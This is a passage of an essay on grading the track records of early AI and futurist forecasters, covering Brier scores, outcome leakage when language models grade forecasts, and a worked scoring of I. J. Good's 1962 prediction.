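For direction: between 7 ÷ 9 ≈ 78% and 8 ÷ 9 ≈ 89%

The score for Simon and Newell's four predictions depends even more on whether the deadline counts. The one about music is too vague to grade. With the 1967 deadline, the other three score 0 out of 3. Without it, the psychology prediction also becomes too vague to grade, and the remaining two score 2 out of 2.

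Karnofsky and Luu were also asking different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can sometimes make surprising forecasts that come true, and a hit rate of 40 or 50 per cent is encouraging for that purpose. Luu wanted to know whether a reader should rely on someone's next prediction, and he noted that a person who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 per cent right can still advertise 20 successes. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply, also attributed the dispute largely to different ways of judging a track record.

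Luu's standard suits the claim that the pioneers got nearly everything right, because that claim is about their success rate. Karnofsky's standard is enough to answer someone who says they were just guessing.

### Forty-five per cent right, and far too sure

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (not the founder of cybernetics) published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected products of professional futurism. A 2002 paper by Richard Albright graded its forecasts of technology. Karnofsky reports that about 45 per cent were accurate, and that Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to have been 90 to 95 per cent confident in them. If they meant 90 per cent each time, their average Brier score would be:

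0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Someone who gave each of the same forecasts a 45 per cent chance would have scored about 0.25. Karnofsky therefore separates choosing poor forecasts from being overconfident in them, two failings that people often confuse. Kahn and Wiener chose forecasts that had a fair chance of coming true, which is hard if the forecasts are interesting, but they badly overstated their confidence. He sees a pattern of people getting 40 to 50 per cent of interesting predictions right.

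But the percentage means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Karnofsky mentions two other studies that found overall accuracy of 76 and 37 per cent, and he couldn't interpret either figure without a feel for the predictions themselves. Overconfidence also harms anyone who acts on a forecast. A company that planned its factories around the Kahn and Wiener list would have been wrong more often than right.

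### Letting a language model do the grading

This work is slow, so people have begun to use language models for it. In December 2025 Karpathy used one to grade decade-old forum threads. *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* reports promising early results from an ongoing effort to automate parts of Arb's method, and asks what evidence would persuade readers to trust the grades.

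A model is well suited to the first stage because it can read everything a person published, list each statement about the future, and quote it so that somebody can check it. Arb covered a third of three writers' non-fiction, and a model could cover the rest. The model may still miss forecasts or invent them, so a person should search a random sample of pages by hand and compare the results with the model's list.

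A model can also help grade forecasts that have a clear criterion. Whether a computer was world chess champion in 1967, for example, is a question of fact, and the model's answer is easy to check if it gives a source.

A model trained on recent texts can't reliably produce a comparison forecast showing what an informed person would have expected in 1957. Even if it is told to forget everything since then, the instruction doesn't remove what it learned about the outcome. Suppose it gives a 90 per cent chance that a computer will beat the world chess champion by the end of 1997. Its Brier score is 0.01, which would be superb for a human forecaster, but the score doesn't measure the model's forecasting skill because its training texts report Deep Blue's victory. This problem is called outcome leakage, and it resembles the trouble that Fischhoff's students had in ignoring an ending they had read.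 Only a model trained entirely on texts from before the forecast could avoid it.

Leakage can affect the grading too. A model whose training data shows which idea succeeded may read that idea into a vague sentence, or rate a successful forecast as harder to make than it was. Hiding the author's name won't help much with a passage as famous as Turing's, because the model will probably recognise it. Ten runs of one model can't replace ten graders, because the runs share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.

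A fairly easy way to check for this problem is to give the model obscure forecasts with invented outcomes, so that some appear to have come true and others to have failed, and ask it what each author claimed and how difficult the claim was. If the answers change with the outcome, hindsight is affecting how the model interprets the text. Until a model passes such a test, people should rate difficulty and judge the vague cases themselves, using sources from the forecaster's own time.

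### Scoring one paragraph of Good's

Anyone who wants to score the pioneers in bulk could combine the best features of these exercises in seven steps:

1. Choose the authors and texts by a written rule, and publish the list before grading anything.
2. Have two people, or a person and a model, separately take out every forecast. Keep any forecast that either of them finds.
3. Group claims that depend on one another, and count a shared date once.
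4. Write down each criterion, and decide how late a forecast may be. A quarter of the original time span seems generous enough for "about".
5. Ask people who haven't seen the grades to rate difficulty from sources of the same year, and to write a comparison forecast.
6. Have at least three graders work alone, without the author's name where possible. Publish every grade and the spread.
7. Report the results separately for possibility, route, order, date and consequences, and say how many claims were still open or too vague.

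Good's 1962 paragraph about the lizard and the baby Newton, which Muehlhauser reprints, is a useful test case because it contains several linked claims and one date.

| What Good expected | Heading | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The main problem would perhaps be to reach the underlying intelligence of a small lizard | Order | Partly right |
| Going from the lizard to a baby would probably cost many times more | Route | Still open |
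| Going from the baby to the baby Newton would cost only a little more | Route | Still open |
| People could educate the machine and ask it to design a better one | Possibility | Still open |
| Science would then develop explosively, and machines could take on all its hardest problems | Consequences | Still open |
| All this would happen by 1978 | Date | Wrong |
| It would cost roughly $50 million to $5 billion | Route | Still open |

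Good's forecast looked 16 years ahead, from 1962 to 1978. Allowing a margin of a quarter of that time extends the date to 1982, but the forecast is still wrong. Someone who said in 1962 that no such machine would exist within 16 years would have been right.

If a partly right claim earns half a point, the score depends on what the grader does with the date:

The date counts once: 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25%

The date counts against each of the five stages, from the lizard to the explosion: 0.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 8%

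The grader ignores the date: 0.5 ÷ 1 = 50%

Step 3 selects the first of these. But the 25 per cent score is based on only two settled claims, too few to measure Good's accuracy well. The other five of the seven claims in this paragraph can't yet count for or against him. A grader would need to add the rest of his forecasts before comparing him with anyone.
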